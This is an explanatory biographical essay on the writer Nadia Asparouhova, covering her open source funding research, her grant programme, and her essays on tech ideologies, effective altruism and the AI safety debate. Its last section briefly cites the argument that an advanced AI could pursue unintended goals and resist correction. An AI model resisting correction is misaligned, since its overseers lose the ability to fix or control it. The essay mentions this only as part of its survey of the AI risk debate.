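# Nadia Asparouhova: from open source research to essays on the ideologies of the tech industry

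## The Ford Foundation report on open source software, 2015–2016

Nadia Asparouhova is an American writer and independent researcher who studies the tech industry and the people who build, fund and argue about its products. She published as Nadia Eghbal until the early 2020s, including her 2020 book *Working in Public*, which Tablet magazine now credits to Asparouhova. She first studied open source software, for five years by her own count, then turned to the ideologies of Silicon Valley, and later to ideas that don't spread easily and to advanced meditation.

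Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and redistribute. Companies and individuals can build on the same code, usually without paying for it. The code still needs maintainers, who review the changes that other people propose, fix faults and answer users. Economists would class the code as a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to shut people out. People who benefit from a public good whether or not they pay tend not to pay, and economists call them free riders.

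Asparouhova opened *Roads and Bridges*, her 2016 report, published as Eghbal, with the case of OpenSSL, a free set of encryption tools that a group of security experts started in Britain in 1998. By 2014 two-thirds of web servers used it to protect passwords and card numbers sent over the internet. One developer, Stephen Henson, worked on it full time. He earned a fifth as much as Steve Marquess, a consultant to the US Department of Defense. Marquess had assumed that a large, well-funded team worked on the code. When he learned otherwise, he set up a foundation to raise money, but donations never passed $2,000 a year. Contract work brought in more, though never a million dollars, and much of that went on security testing and servers.

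In April 2014, engineers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon separately discovered a flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, that had been in OpenSSL since a 2011 update. It could let an attacker capture passwords and other sensitive data, and it affected Instagram, Gmail and Netflix. Two-thirds of servers used OpenSSL, but the flaw exposed a smaller share. Marquess wrote that he was not surprised his overworked volunteers had missed it and that "the mystery is why it hasn't happened more often."

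Reporters at the time gave a similar account. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* reported that the OpenSSL team had 11 developers, with one full-time employee. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Bay Area radio station KALW (2014) that OpenSSL was like public infrastructure without a tax base. Both the diagnosis and the comparison with infrastructure were therefore circulating two years before *Roads and Bridges*. Asparouhova's contribution was to gather many such cases, explain them to people who do not write code, and present them to a large foundation.

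### From venture capital to a Ford grant

She came to the problem through her work in funding. In *Nadia Eghbal* (2016), an interview for the Techies Project, she described working as a consultant to nonprofits and then at GreatSchools, a nonprofit website with free data on schools. She taught herself to code, started a food company with a roommate and sold it, and joined Collaborative Fund, a venture capital firm, after one of the partners liked a blog post of hers. She left after a year. In her farewell post, *Es Muss Sein* (2015), she explained that she had joined to work on a steadier, moderate-return alternative to venture capital but ended up making early-stage investments for the firm. Next she wanted to find "new ways to direct capital towards valuable ideas that power the internet."

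Open source was not on her list because she assumed that somebody already paid for it. Friends told her to look for a public good that needed help. Then she began reading what maintainers wrote about exhaustion and stress. She had no job and no real plan at the time, she told the Changelog podcast in 2020. She interviewed maintainers and announced in a blog post that she would do her research in public, which drew more maintainers to her. Ethan Zuckerman of the MIT Center for Civic Media introduced her to Jenny Toomey of the Ford Foundation, who suggested that she turn the findings into a report. Ford was funding the work by the end of January 2016, when her first Changelog interview came out.

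Asparouhova knew she had no standing among programmers. In 2020 she recalled telling sceptics that they didn't need to believe her, but should go and look at the people whose code everyone was using. *Roads and Bridges* follows that approach, drawing mainly on interviews, emails and developers' blog posts, along with the few surveys she could find.

### The argument and its evidence

She began by showing how much companies depend on open source. In a 2015 survey by Black Duck, a company that helps clients manage open source, 78 percent of 1,300 companies said they built software for customers on it, nearly double the share in 2010. The investor Mark Suster recalled spending $2.5 million on infrastructure to start a company in 1999, before free components cut the software bill by 90 percent. Instagram used a small tool for prompting people to rate an app. Arash Payan, a freelance developer,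 maintained the tool without pay.

Much of this code depends on very few people. A team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil studied 133 heavily used projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and found that 64 percent depended on one or two developers to survive. This is the best figure in *Roads and Bridges*, but it doesn't show whether those developers were paid, since a company may employ them. Asparouhova relied on individual stories for evidence about pay. Eric Holscher and a partner worked full time without a steady income on a site that hosted the instruction manuals of 18,000 software projects. Holscher called it a labour of love. Other maintainers wanted a reputation that would get them hired, or felt obliged to strangers who had come to depend on them.

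Users don't pay, partly because of free riding and partly because a company that pays for shared code also helps competitors that pay nothing. Many people also believed, as Asparouhova had, that someone had already solved the problem. GitHub had made it far easier to take code and to ask for changes. It held 2 million repositories, or stores of code, in 2011 and over 35 million by 2016. Noah Kantrowitz, a longtime Python developer, wrote that in the early days most people who used a project also contributed to it, and that now very few did. By this account, a project's success made things worse, because each new user could add to the maintainer's work without doing any of it.

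Asparouhova sorted the costs into direct ones, such as security holes and outages, and indirect ones, such as slower innovation and the loss of skilled people. Her strongest example is RubyGems.org, a site where programmers download components written in the Ruby language, because paid staff might well have prevented its 2013 break-in. Someone had found a security flaw, and the volunteers who ran the site planned to fix it at the weekend, but an intruder got in first. The volunteers then had to rebuild the servers, some of them on their own holiday time.

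The left-pad affair of 2016 is weaker evidence, because a salary would not have settled the dispute behind it. A developer, Azer Koçulu, fell out over a trademark with the company that runs npm, a similar service for JavaScript, and withdrew everything he had published there. One package, left-pad, was only a few lines long, and its removal broke software all over the world. Asparouhova's main example of slow progress, a split between two rival versions of a Python tool that lasted from 2008 to 2013, had as much to do with an author who resisted outside changes as with a shortage of money. Nobody can know whether two more paid developers would have caught Heartbleed, and she offered no comparison with the failure rate of commercial software. She acknowledged that information on which projects needed help was "mostly anecdotal."

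### Who might pay

About a quarter of *Roads and Bridges* concerns ways of paying for the work, most of which somebody had already tried.

| Source of money | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties for single tasks | IBM offered up to $5,000 a task | They buy features, seldom upkeep, and attract people who collect and leave |
| Support services | Red Hat, with revenue of about $2 billion a year | Few projects have that many corporate customers |
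| Paid licences | Fair Source, free up to a set number of users | The code is no longer open source, and nobody would pay to use a programming language |
| Crowdfunding | 507 backers gave £17,952 for work on Django, a tool for building websites | The money comes once, for a task the developer can define in advance |
| Tips | 122 teams on the site Gratipay shared $1,000 a week | The average is under $40 a month per team |
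| A job at a company | Engine Yard employed several Ruby maintainers | When it cut back, several projects lost their full-time people almost at once |
| A project's own foundation | The Linux Foundation managed $30 million a year; Django's took in under $60,000 | Corporate sponsors favour the largest projects |

Funding tends to go to new features and famous projects, while small projects need little money. The projects that struggle are mid-sized, too much work for one person's spare time and too little known to attract a sponsor. Maintainers who had found a way to pay themselves often told Asparouhova that they were lucky, and she observed that this kind of luck lasts only a year or two.

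Her recommendations were modest compared with the problem she described. She did not ask for a specific sum or propose a new agency, and she thought it was too early to say what long-term support should look like. She wanted funders to work with existing communities instead of centralising authority, help maintainers plan three to five years ahead, and pay for documentation and management as well as code. She also called for better measures of who uses which software, common standards across projects, a wider pool of contributors, and clear company rules on whether staff may contribute during working hours (27 percent of companies had a formal policy). Finally, she wanted governments to understand the field better. In 2014 the US tax authority had refused charitable status to the Yorba Foundation, which made free software for Linux, partly because businesses could also use the software.

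Many programmers distrusted the idea of funding open source with money. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, argued in 2013 that open source had succeeded because it ran on social norms, and that market norms might corrupt it. Others feared that people would start projects just to win funding. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, gave $5,000 to a small project in 2008 and found months later that its author had not spent any of it and did not know how to. Programmers also worried about who would control projects. After the author of Express, a widely used JavaScript framework, handed it to a company called StrongLoop, the remaining lead maintainer accused the company of killing the community of contributors.

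Asparouhova reported these objections herself and granted that some might be justified. She answered that projects need time and people more than money. But OpenSSL's experience suggests a harder problem. After Heartbleed, the project had enough money to employ four full-time developers for three years, so the team stopped taking contracts and lost the client work that Marquess had spent years building up. He feared that the team would be worse off than before when the grants ended. A writer in ACM Queue complained that the money had arrived only after the disaster, and that paying for OpenSSL did not help other neglected projects.

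### Where the comparison with roads holds

The title's comparison of open source software to roads and bridges works best for upkeep. American governments spent $416 billion on transport and water infrastructure in 2014, and 57 percent of that went on running and repairing what already existed. People take encryption for granted much as they do bridges, but if they accept that a bridge needs inspecting, they can see why an encryption library such as OpenSSL does too.

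Asparouhova recognised that open source software differs from physical infrastructure in its ownership. A public authority decides to build a bridge, owns it and can tax the people who live near it, whereas nobody decides which programming tools the world will adopt, and no government can tax all of their users. The largest donation to OpenSSL after Heartbleed, $160,000, came from Smartisan, a Chinese phone maker. Her two models of public investment, Eisenhower's interstate highways and Carnegie's libraries, each had one powerful champion, which fits poorly with her advice to leave authority dispersed.

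Code also tends to become obsolete faster than physical infrastructure. The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 and, by her account, had no major renovation until 2010, whereas a popular software framework can lose its following in a few years. Funders therefore have to judge which code to maintain and which to abandon. Unlike with a bridge, users who dislike how a software project is run can copy it and develop their own version. Developers unhappy with the company behind Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers, did this in 2014, and the two groups reunited under a foundation the next year.

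Asparouhova's warning of a "tragedy of the commons" was also loose economics. The term describes a situation in which users exhaust a shared resource, as herders exhaust a pasture, but copying a program does not use up its code. Users instead wear out the maintainer, who has to read their complaints. Asparouhova moved towards this view herself after she took a job at GitHub later in 2016.

### What funders did next

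A reviewer on the blog Stormy's Corner called *Roads and Bridges* "a great read" and warned that it was closer to a short book than a blog post. The report led to more work at the Ford Foundation, which published a summary of Asparouhova's argument and said it was working with her and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation on a first round of grants. In 2018 Ford and Sloan jointly funded thirteen research projects, and an announcement listed by Ford puts funding for digital infrastructure research at $1.3 million. Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations joined them for a second call in 2020.

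These grants paid for research on maintainers rather than paying maintainers themselves. One team studied how far wages already support open source work, and another studied how to measure the gap between a project's importance and the care it gets. Implicit Development Environments' *Roadwork ahead* offers funders advice based on 26 interviews. The research addressed her complaint about anecdotal evidence more directly than Marquess's complaint about salaries. She also can't take credit for the two main pooled funds of the period, which predated her report. After Heartbleed, thirteen companies pledged nearly $4 million over three years to the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative, and Mozilla put up $1 million in 2015.

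Ford now states on the research programme's page that it is not seeking proposals. A newer nonprofit, the Open Source Endowment, is trying to give maintainers a lasting source of income through an endowment fund, as many universities do for themselves.

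## GitHub, Protocol Labs, Substack and the book Working in Public, 2016–2021

*Roads and Bridges* won Asparouhova readers among programmers, but it gave her no obvious way to make a living from research. In a 2020 interview with The Pull Request, a newsletter about the tech industry, she recalled that people at prestigious institutions had suggested a doctorate. They told her that in five or six years she might count as an expert and be invited to speak, though she was already receiving such invitations. Book publishers objected that the report cited no academic literature, and said a book version would need a foreword by someone with a PhD. In tech, the usual advice was to start a company or become an investor.

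She joined GitHub in 2016 and spent almost two years there, working to improve the experience of open source developers. She did her research on nights and weekends, which she called "a recipe for creative exhaustion" in *I'm joining Protocol Labs*, the post announcing her next job. She left GitHub on 18 April 2018 and started in mid-May at Protocol Labs, the company behind IPFS, a system for sharing files without a central server. Her job was to develop economic models of how people produce software. She wrote that this kind of paid research was "extremely rare" in tech and that few companies organised their funding around hard problems with long timelines. She also took up a visiting fellowship at Harvard Kennedy School.

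After about two years she moved to Substack, a platform where writers publish and sell newsletters, to work on its writers' experience. Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe, published *Working in Public* in 2020, while she was at Substack. Other publishers had told her to expect an 18-month wait after she delivered the manuscript. She sent Stripe Press a partial draft at about one o'clock on a Sunday night and had an answer by noon on Monday.

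### Helium Grants

From about 2017 to 2019 Asparouhova also ran Helium Grants, which gave individuals $1,000 to $5,000 with no conditions. In *Seed stage philanthropy*, she traced the idea to a $36,000 grant she received from the Compton Foundation straight out of college. The foundation had to pass the money through her university because, she explained, American foundations can't count gifts to individuals as charitable spending. The Ford Foundation had paid her as a contractor in 2016, outside its normal grants budget.

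She avoided all this by setting up no legal entity and sending the money through PayPal, Venmo or TransferWise, usually within days. The recipients' work ranged from cancer research to weightlifting. She reported in *Advice on starting a microgrant program* that by the time she suspended the programme, she had read about 4,000 applications and given nearly $40,000 to 26 people, roughly $1,500 each. Most of the money came from sponsors who had found the website on their own.

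Many applicants told her the validation mattered more than the money. She had kept the 2018 recipients' names private because she worried she would seem to be giving for show, but she decided to publish future names. She also gave up on having no strings at all, at least in the sense of never hearing from recipients again, because she wanted to know what they did next. She came to think her original offer to fund "whatever you can't stop thinking about" was unfair, since there were whole subjects she would never fund, so she narrowed it to independent research. She advised other donors to be specific about the field but vague about the ideal applicant, because everyone will write like a motivated self-starter if asked for one.

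Both posts report the number of applications and payments but almost no results from the recipients' work. They are therefore useful for learning how to run a small grant programme but provide only weak evidence that such grants lead to discoveries.

### What it costs to keep code alive

Asparouhova had begun her research by asking who pays for open source. *Working in Public*, which according to New Books Network draws on hundreds of interviews with developers, is more about who does the work and what wears them out. She distinguishes a piece of code from the project that produces it. A published version is a public good, and copying it costs almost nothing. But users also report faults, ask questions and propose changes, and a maintainer who spends an hour on one of these can't spend it on another. She therefore treated the maintainer's attention as the resource that people can exhaust,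 and wrote that the job becomes untenable because of "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention." This corrects the loose use of "tragedy of the commons" in *Roads and Bridges*.

Chapter notes in *Book Club*, a thread on the software company Fission's forum, list the expenses and work she counted in maintaining software. Distributing it at scale costs money. The servers behind PyPI, the site where programmers download Python packages, cost $2 million to $3 million a year, which the hosting company Fastly donated. Old code needs rewriting as the software around it changes. In a 2018 Stripe study, developers spent 42 percent of their time on maintenance. Enjoyment can motivate someone to write a program, but it seldom lasts through years of reviewing other people's changes to it.

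The usual advice to tired maintainers was to recruit more contributors. *Making is Show Business now* (2020), Alex Danco's essay on the book, traces the origin of this advice. In 1975 the engineer Fred Brooks had warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because somebody has to train and coordinate them. Open source communities in the 1990s, most notably Linux, seemed to escape this rule, and people concluded that more volunteers would always help. Maintainers privately told Asparouhova that recruitment drives made them anxious, because the drives brought in poor contributions that someone had to review. She had herself recommended a wider pool of contributors in 2016, so the book revises her own advice as well as the conventional view.

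She attributed much of the change to GitHub. Projects used to have their own tools and customs, and a newcomer who had made the effort to learn them was likely to stay. On GitHub every project works much the same way, so a stranger can propose a change in minutes and never come back. In *Learning from Open Source Communities*, a podcast with Sonal Chokshi recorded for the book's launch, Asparouhova compared this to a highway reaching a small town and filling it with tourists.

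The comparison matters to her argument because of Elinor Ostrom's research on how fishing and forest communities share a resource without ruining it. Ostrom, a political economist, found that successful groups have clear boundaries and members who know one another and expect to stay. A popular GitHub project may have none of these. Asparouhova responded that anyone may use a project's code, but that this doesn't entitle everyone to help make it, a distinction open source culture had blurred.

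### Federations, clubs, stadiums and toys

If recruitment helps some projects and hurts others, maintainers need to know which kind they have. Asparouhova sorted projects by their growth in users and contributors.

| Type | User growth | Contributor growth | Example | How it tends to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation | High | High | Rust, a programming language | Working groups, votes and often a foundation |
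| Club | Low | High | Astropy, a set of Python tools for astronomy | Users and contributors are largely the same people |
| Stadium | High | Low | Babel, which converts new JavaScript into a form that older browsers can run | One or a few maintainers serve a large crowd |
| Toy | Low | Low | ssh-chat, a chat program for the command line | A personal project |

Federations are the projects most people picture when they think of open source, yet by one estimate in the book they make up less than 3 percent of the total. According to Zhang's (2024) reading notes on *Working in Public*, people who make toys don't expect contributions or care whether anyone is watching. Asparouhova said little about toys. She was interested in stadiums, which she considered newer and more common than people realised.

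A calculation in the book shows how requests for help can overwhelm the maintainer of a stadium. Suppose that one user in a thousand needs help each day, or about one request per person every three years, and that each request takes ten minutes. A company with a billion users would need 20,833 full-time support staff. At the same rates, a project with 10,000 users would produce ten requests a day, or an hour and forty minutes of work, which a committed volunteer might manage in the evenings. With 100,000 users, the requests would take almost 17 hours a day, not counting time spent writing code. Real users of a small library probably ask for help less often, but the work still grows with the number of users while the number of maintainers doesn't. The developer Nolan Lawson, whom Asparouhova quoted, described being "punished" for success with GitHub notifications.

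More contributors would relieve Lawson only if they took over some of this work, but one-off contributors usually add to it. Another maintainer in the book complained about going back and forth with people over mistakes they could have caught by rereading their own changes. For a stadium, Asparouhova suggested automating the checks, writing better documentation, getting users to answer one another's questions, and refusing more requests. Some maintainers deliberately keep their projects off GitHub to make them harder to find.

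She also thought that maintainers should stop pretending to run a democracy. In the Pull Request interview, she said that if a stranger turned up once at a hobby group and told the members how to run it, they would ask who this person was. She described the stadium model as leaning towards the authoritarian, and meant this as permission for the people who do the work to make the decisions. That is easier to accept for a small library than for one that thousands of companies depend on, and users can't always leave. As she acknowledged to Chokshi, anyone who starts a rival version has to persuade every other project that relies on the original to switch.

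### How few people do the work

The first passage in Goodreads' *Working in Public Quotes* cites a study which found that in more than 85 percent of the projects examined, less than 5 percent of developers accounted for over 95 percent of the code and discussion. The study is probably *Why Software Projects need Heroes* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), which covered 1,037 projects from a list that GitHub had chosen to showcase. It excluded projects with fewer than eight contributors, so the concentration isn't simply an effect of counting people who work alone.

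Majumder and colleagues called these dominant developers heroes. When the team picked out heroes by who had changed whose code, a median of 58 percent of the heroes' changes introduced a bug, against 75 percent for everyone else. These rates are rough because the team identified bugs partly from keywords in developers' messages. Still, the comparison somewhat supports Asparouhova's view that a project with one or two people in charge may be working properly. The heroes' lower bug rate also makes losing such a person more serious.

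Her other main figure is that nearly half of the contributors to 275 popular GitHub projects had made only one change, and that these casual contributors together made less than 2 percent of all changes. The numbers match those in *More Common Than You Think*, by Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa, who took a kinder view of casual contributors. They inspected 384 of the one-off changes by hand and classed 30 percent as bug fixes and 19 percent as new features. They then surveyed maintainers and received 64 replies. Twelve complained about the time spent reviewing newcomers' code, ten saw no notable problem, and the overall impression was that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

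This is a problem for Asparouhova, but a smaller one than it seems. Pinto and colleagues counted only changes that projects had accepted. Their count leaves out the proposals a maintainer reads, discusses and turns down, and the questions from confused users, which also take up attention. The 2 percent figure therefore measures how little of the finished code casual contributors write, not how much of a maintainer's week they use up. It also can't identify a project as a stadium, because in the same data 39 percent of contributors to Linux, one of her model federations, had made only one change, and they supplied about 1 percent of the total. The book's evidence that participation exhausts people is still mostly what maintainers told her.

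### Maintainers as online creators

Asparouhova thought that the maintainer of a stadium project had more in common with someone on YouTube or Twitch, a live video site, than with a member of a 1990s mailing list. Both work in front of a large audience who feel they know them, and neither can return the attention. Changes in how programmers write code had increased the resemblance. JavaScript developers in particular now build software from many small packages, and one person may publish hundreds. She likened this change to the move from blog posts to tweets, where readers follow the author more than any single piece.

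If reputation attaches to the person, money can too. Sindre Sorhus, who has published a very large number of small JavaScript packages, lives partly on personal sponsorship. Evan You, the creator of the web framework Vue.js, had a personal page on the subscription site Patreon and a separate fund for the project. Asparouhova expected subscriptions to become more important because they pay for continuing work. She told Chokshi that she was by then working at Substack, whose business is subscriptions.

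But she also pointed out that the comparison fails when a maintainer disappears, because other people's software may break, whereas followers of a popular Instagram account that goes silent are only disappointed. Developers also become known for creating a project and gain little further reputation by maintaining it for another five years, even as the work increases. This is a serious problem for funding based on reputation, since it would pay best for the work that people already do for pleasure.

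### Reception and criticism

Reviewers mostly liked the book. The Pull Request called it the definitive work on open source. Terence Eden rated it "excellent" in *Book Review* (2021), written during the alarm over a security flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into much commercial software. Five years after *Roads and Bridges*, Log4j's developers were essentially volunteers, and Eden recommended the book partly for its ideas on funding such projects.

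Ben Wolfson, reviewing the book for the technology community Reboot in *New Event*, noted that it deals mainly with projects on GitHub, and wished that Asparouhova had said more about the future. The two studies above have the same limit, because they drew their samples from GitHub. Asparouhova was aware of projects elsewhere, and one person she interviewed compared Drupal, a system for running websites that had kept off GitHub, to the Basques, with a territory and customs of its own. But the best test of whether GitHub causes casual participation would be to compare similar projects on and off the site, and her figures don't allow that. A reader on the site BookWyrm, luxon, thought the book dwelt too much on software that other developers use.

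A commenter under Eden's review complained more harshly that Asparouhova counted only code changes as contributions and ignored institutions such as GitHub itself and venture capital. The first criticism is too strong, since by Zhang's account she discussed people who teach, answer questions and report bugs, though she often classed them as active users. The second has more merit. She gave GitHub a whole chapter and urged platforms to give developers better control over who can interact with them, but her explanation relies mainly on the habits of individuals. This can miss questions about how companies and foundations share costs. Log4j's maintainers, for example, were unpaid even though the project belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, one of the best-known institutions in open source.

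The *Book Club* notes objected to the creator model itself. By one 2020 estimate, 0.4 percent of YouTube channels take most of the views and income, and maintainers who lived on sponsorship might end up with the same split. The notes looked at the packages that Fission's own software relied on and asked how many of their authors could ever be celebrities. For the rest, Asparouhova offered the alternative of paying through the project. She noted that companies care more about the code than about its author, and that this approach makes the money easier to track and keeps knowledge from leaving with one person. Django, the website-building tool, already raised money this way to employ people for specific maintenance work.

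## Essays on tech ideologies, effective altruism and AI safety, 2021–2025

After *Working in Public*, Asparouhova turned from the people who write free software to the people who have made money in tech. In the early 2020s she noticed that the tech industry, which had mostly built and funded startups, was now starting movements and dealing with public institutions, and she wanted to know why. She used "tech" loosely, and on the podcast Idea Machines she defined it as a culture more than a business industry.

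The economist Tyler Cowen gave her the initial funding through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. His announcement on Marginal Revolution, *Emergent Ventures winners, eighteenth cohort* (2022), lists a grant "to study and write on philanthropy for tech and crypto wealth." Cosmos Ventures, another small grant programme, later sponsored a seminar on Silicon Valley's ideology that she and a collaborator, Tim Hwang, held at the Sloan Foundation's offices in autumn 2024.

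Some of her backers belong to the scene she was describing. Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, started the "progress studies" movement, which she wrote about, and Stripe's press had published her book. According to a profile of Cowen on the website of the bank Westpac, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel have backed his grant programmes. Cowen told the American Economic Association that he alone decides which proposals to fund. Asparouhova is open about her sympathies. In a December 2022 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Nadia Asparouhova — Tech elites, democracy, open source, & philanthropy*, she said that she didn't feel "wealth critical at all" and was excited to see rich patrons paying for independent writing. She was writing about tech's wealthy as a sympathetic insider, though nothing suggests that a funder dictated her conclusions.

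### Idea machines

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. It draws on utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that most improves everyone's wellbeing. In *Idea machines* (May 2022), Asparouhova wrote that she was not an effective altruist but that other groups could learn from how EA worked. She called EA the best example of an idea machine, "a network of operators, thinkers, and funders, centered around an ideology," that turns ideas into outcomes.

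By Asparouhova's account, an idea machine begins with an ideology distinctive enough to attract a community. The members swap ideas and settle on an agenda for putting the ideology into practice, and one or more major funders then pay for it. Some members become operators, who run the projects, and others become scene builders, who recruit newcomers and keep the community going. Either may set up support organisations to strengthen the group's values and working methods. She wrote that members without an agenda are just like-minded people, and that they need money to act on one.

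EA had all of this. Its community formed around Oxford University and LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason more clearly. Its support organisations included GiveWell, which recommends charities, and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the early 2010s Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, became its major funders and helped create the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Newcomers who asked where to start could get clear suggestions, ranging from giving away part of their salary to founding a charity.

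Asparouhova distinguished idea machines from movements, which pursue a specific outcome and wind down if they achieve it. The campaign to build more housing is one such movement. She considered web3, the effort to rebuild online services on blockchains, a paradigm shift that was too broad and leaderless to be an idea machine. She also excluded rich people's giving that had no ideology of its own, so she left out Jeff Bezos, Musk and Marc Benioff of Salesforce.

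She applied these distinctions loosely. Her list of emerging machines included Schmidt Futures, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, although she said it spent little time on a philosophy or a community. It also included It's Time to Build, the investor Marc Andreessen's 2020 call to action, although it lacked a clear agenda. Her scheme is more useful for identifying what a group lacks than for deciding which groups qualify as machines.

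She argued that large foundations had done this job for most of the twentieth century. Congress investigated them in the 1950s for spreading propaganda, and a 1969 tax law restricted their political influence and added paperwork. She thought looser networks suited the present better because anyone could join them and donors could pay people where they already worked. Foundations also tend to drift from their founders' wishes, though their endowments mean they don't have to keep raising money.

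### The case for many kinds of philanthropy

Asparouhova compared philanthropy to the market for startups, where nobody expects to find a single best company. She argued that no one school of thought can solve social problems for everybody, because people want different kinds of society. She borrowed the scholar Peter Frumkin's distinction between a gift's instrumental value (what it achieves) and its expressive value (what it lets the donor stand for). She wrote that if she gave wherever GiveWell told her to, she might as well pay more tax.

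She also complained that anyone in tech with an idea for improving society that wasn't a startup had to interest either EA or Thiel. Charter cities (new cities with their own laws) had Thiel's support under another name, failed to win over EA and then went years without a backer. Researchers who studied how to improve science had a community but no money until Schmidt Futures and progress studies took up the subject. She argued that more idea machines would give such people more places to seek support.

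Effective altruists can reply that they don't ask people to make every donation by EA standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose writing shaped LessWrong, advised people in a 2009 essay to seek warm feelings and good results separately. A donor can support a local theatre out of affection and pay for malaria nets because they save lives. EA funders also back long shots, and some members prefer slow growth because they fear that too many newcomers at once would dilute the culture.

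The startup comparison doesn't entirely support her argument either. Investors back many different companies, but they judge all of them by the return. Asparouhova accepted that some philanthropic projects are better run than others, but she disagreed with EA about whether anyone can rank the goals themselves, such as funding a vaccine or an opera house. She is right that donors have different values. But when two donors both want to save lives, one can still make a better choice than the other, and much of EA's advice is for donors like them.

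### What became of the predictions

Asparouhova predicted that effective altruism would keep growing but "never become the dominant narrative because it's so morally opinionated." She expected it to behave like the clubs in her book, keeping its members but adding few.

She also listed the Future Fund as an emerging machine and nicknamed it "EA (SBF's Version)" after its backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She wrote that his money had "breathed new life into the machine." Six months later FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. In March 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) counted two "mighty takedowns" of EA within about a week, along with a reply by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew.

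The collapse exposed a gap in her scheme, which relied on funders for money but did not account for where they got it. She had recognized part of this danger when she wrote that an endowment gives foundations security. The Future Fund had no comparable reserve and depended on the success of one business.

Speaking to the Dwarkesh Podcast just after the collapse, she grouped Bankman-Fried with Wall Street and the globalist elite that meets at Davos, not with startup founders. She had already written in May that EA was "genetically more similar to McKinsey," the consulting firm, so she hadn't invented the distinction to protect tech. But calling him a finance person understates tech's connection to the failure, because FTX was also a venture-funded startup and she had put its founder's fund on a list of tech's new idea machines.

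Her prediction of growth is hard to judge because she didn't say how she would measure it. JWS, a regular writer on the EA Forum, later reported that many people were "explicitly or implicitly abandoning the movement." Funding was more stable because Moskovitz and Tuna kept giving. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has continued to make grants. EA survived the loss of one major funder, but only by relying more on the other, which is close to the concentration of money that Asparouhova had complained about.

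The prediction that effective altruism would not dominate looks sound. By 2025 she listed it as one of seven tech movements and called it "a carryover from the early 2010s." Progress studies, whose supporters had barely begun to act on its ideas in 2022, by then had a think tank in Washington that was working with the National Science Foundation to test new ways to fund research.

### AI safety as a "doomer industry"

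AI safety is the field and community concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Asparouhova did not discuss it in "Idea machines," although EA was already funding much of the work. She came to the subject by writing about climate change. In *Mapping out the tribes of climate* (November 2022), she reported that most people who work on climate are not doomers. She also commented on "doomer industries," fields that attract talented people with the prospect of averting a catastrophe. Her newsletter post *Understanding climate as tribes, not a social cause* named AI safety and population decline as other possible examples.

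She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that such fields might fill a gap left by the end of the Cold War, which had given clever people a shared threat to work against. These fields also tend to be close to industries that pay well, which could explain why global poverty attracts fewer people. She called AI itself "still a big mystery box to me right now." She thought people equated AI safety with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and expected more philosophies to form once more people had used AI. More had formed by the time of *A guide to the AI tribes*, and the populist strategist Steve Bannon and the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren had ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

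### "Tech Strikes Back"

Her fullest account of the dispute over AI risk is *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024). She described AI safety as a "cottage research field" that wealthy founders had long supported as a financier might support the arts, without engaging with it seriously. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at first, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI." The niche AI safety subculture had unexpectedly become the public face of the dispute.

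Asparouhova suggested three motives for this caution. Large laboratories may have wanted to befriend regulators before a backlash, or to get rules that suited them. Technologists who prefer to predict people's behavior with mathematics rather than experience may have found AI risk a puzzle they couldn't resist. After venture funding fell in 2022, an anxious industry may have been reassured by the idea that it was important enough to regulate.

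Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement whose name is a jab at EA, was a reaction against this mood. It favours faster technological development and opposes what it sees as fear-driven caution. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on machine learning at a large tech company, announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. The movement grew out of late-night conversations among engineers who felt stifled by large tech companies and embarrassed by the public's hostility to tech. Verdon wanted an ideology in which "engineers and builders are heroes." Asparouhova reported that the founders supported work on aligning AI with human welfare but didn't want fear to be the main guide.

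She placed e/acc in a longer history, borrowing from Thiel to argue that founders in the 2010s were "indefinite" optimists, who expected a better future without designing one. Public anger after the 2016 election shook them, and they split into groups with more concrete plans, such as building housing or reforming science. She thought e/acc, like those groups, reflected a recovery of confidence.

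The views Asparouhova describes can be mistaken for her own. When she describes cautious technologists as "timid and docile," she is giving the e/acc view. Her own view was that accelerationists were sometimes juvenile, and that e/acc had no agenda and might offer no roadmap. She did endorse the change of mood, calling it "a shift in tech culture that is long overdue." She never claimed that advanced AI was safe or estimated how likely a disaster was, but she was not a neutral observer, since she herself called the worry among technologists a "moral panic."

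### Motives and evidence of harm

Asparouhova explained why technologists might find AI risk attractive, but their motives do not settle whether the risk is real. She did not examine the arguments for it, such as the argument that a system more capable than its makers could pursue goals they never intended and resist correction. Her explanations also fit some of those concerned poorly. MIRI turned to these risks in 2005, long before the funding slump, and Bengio was an academic with no commercial laboratory to shield from competitors. At most, the motives she described explain why so many others joined in 2023. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT showed them what the technology could do.

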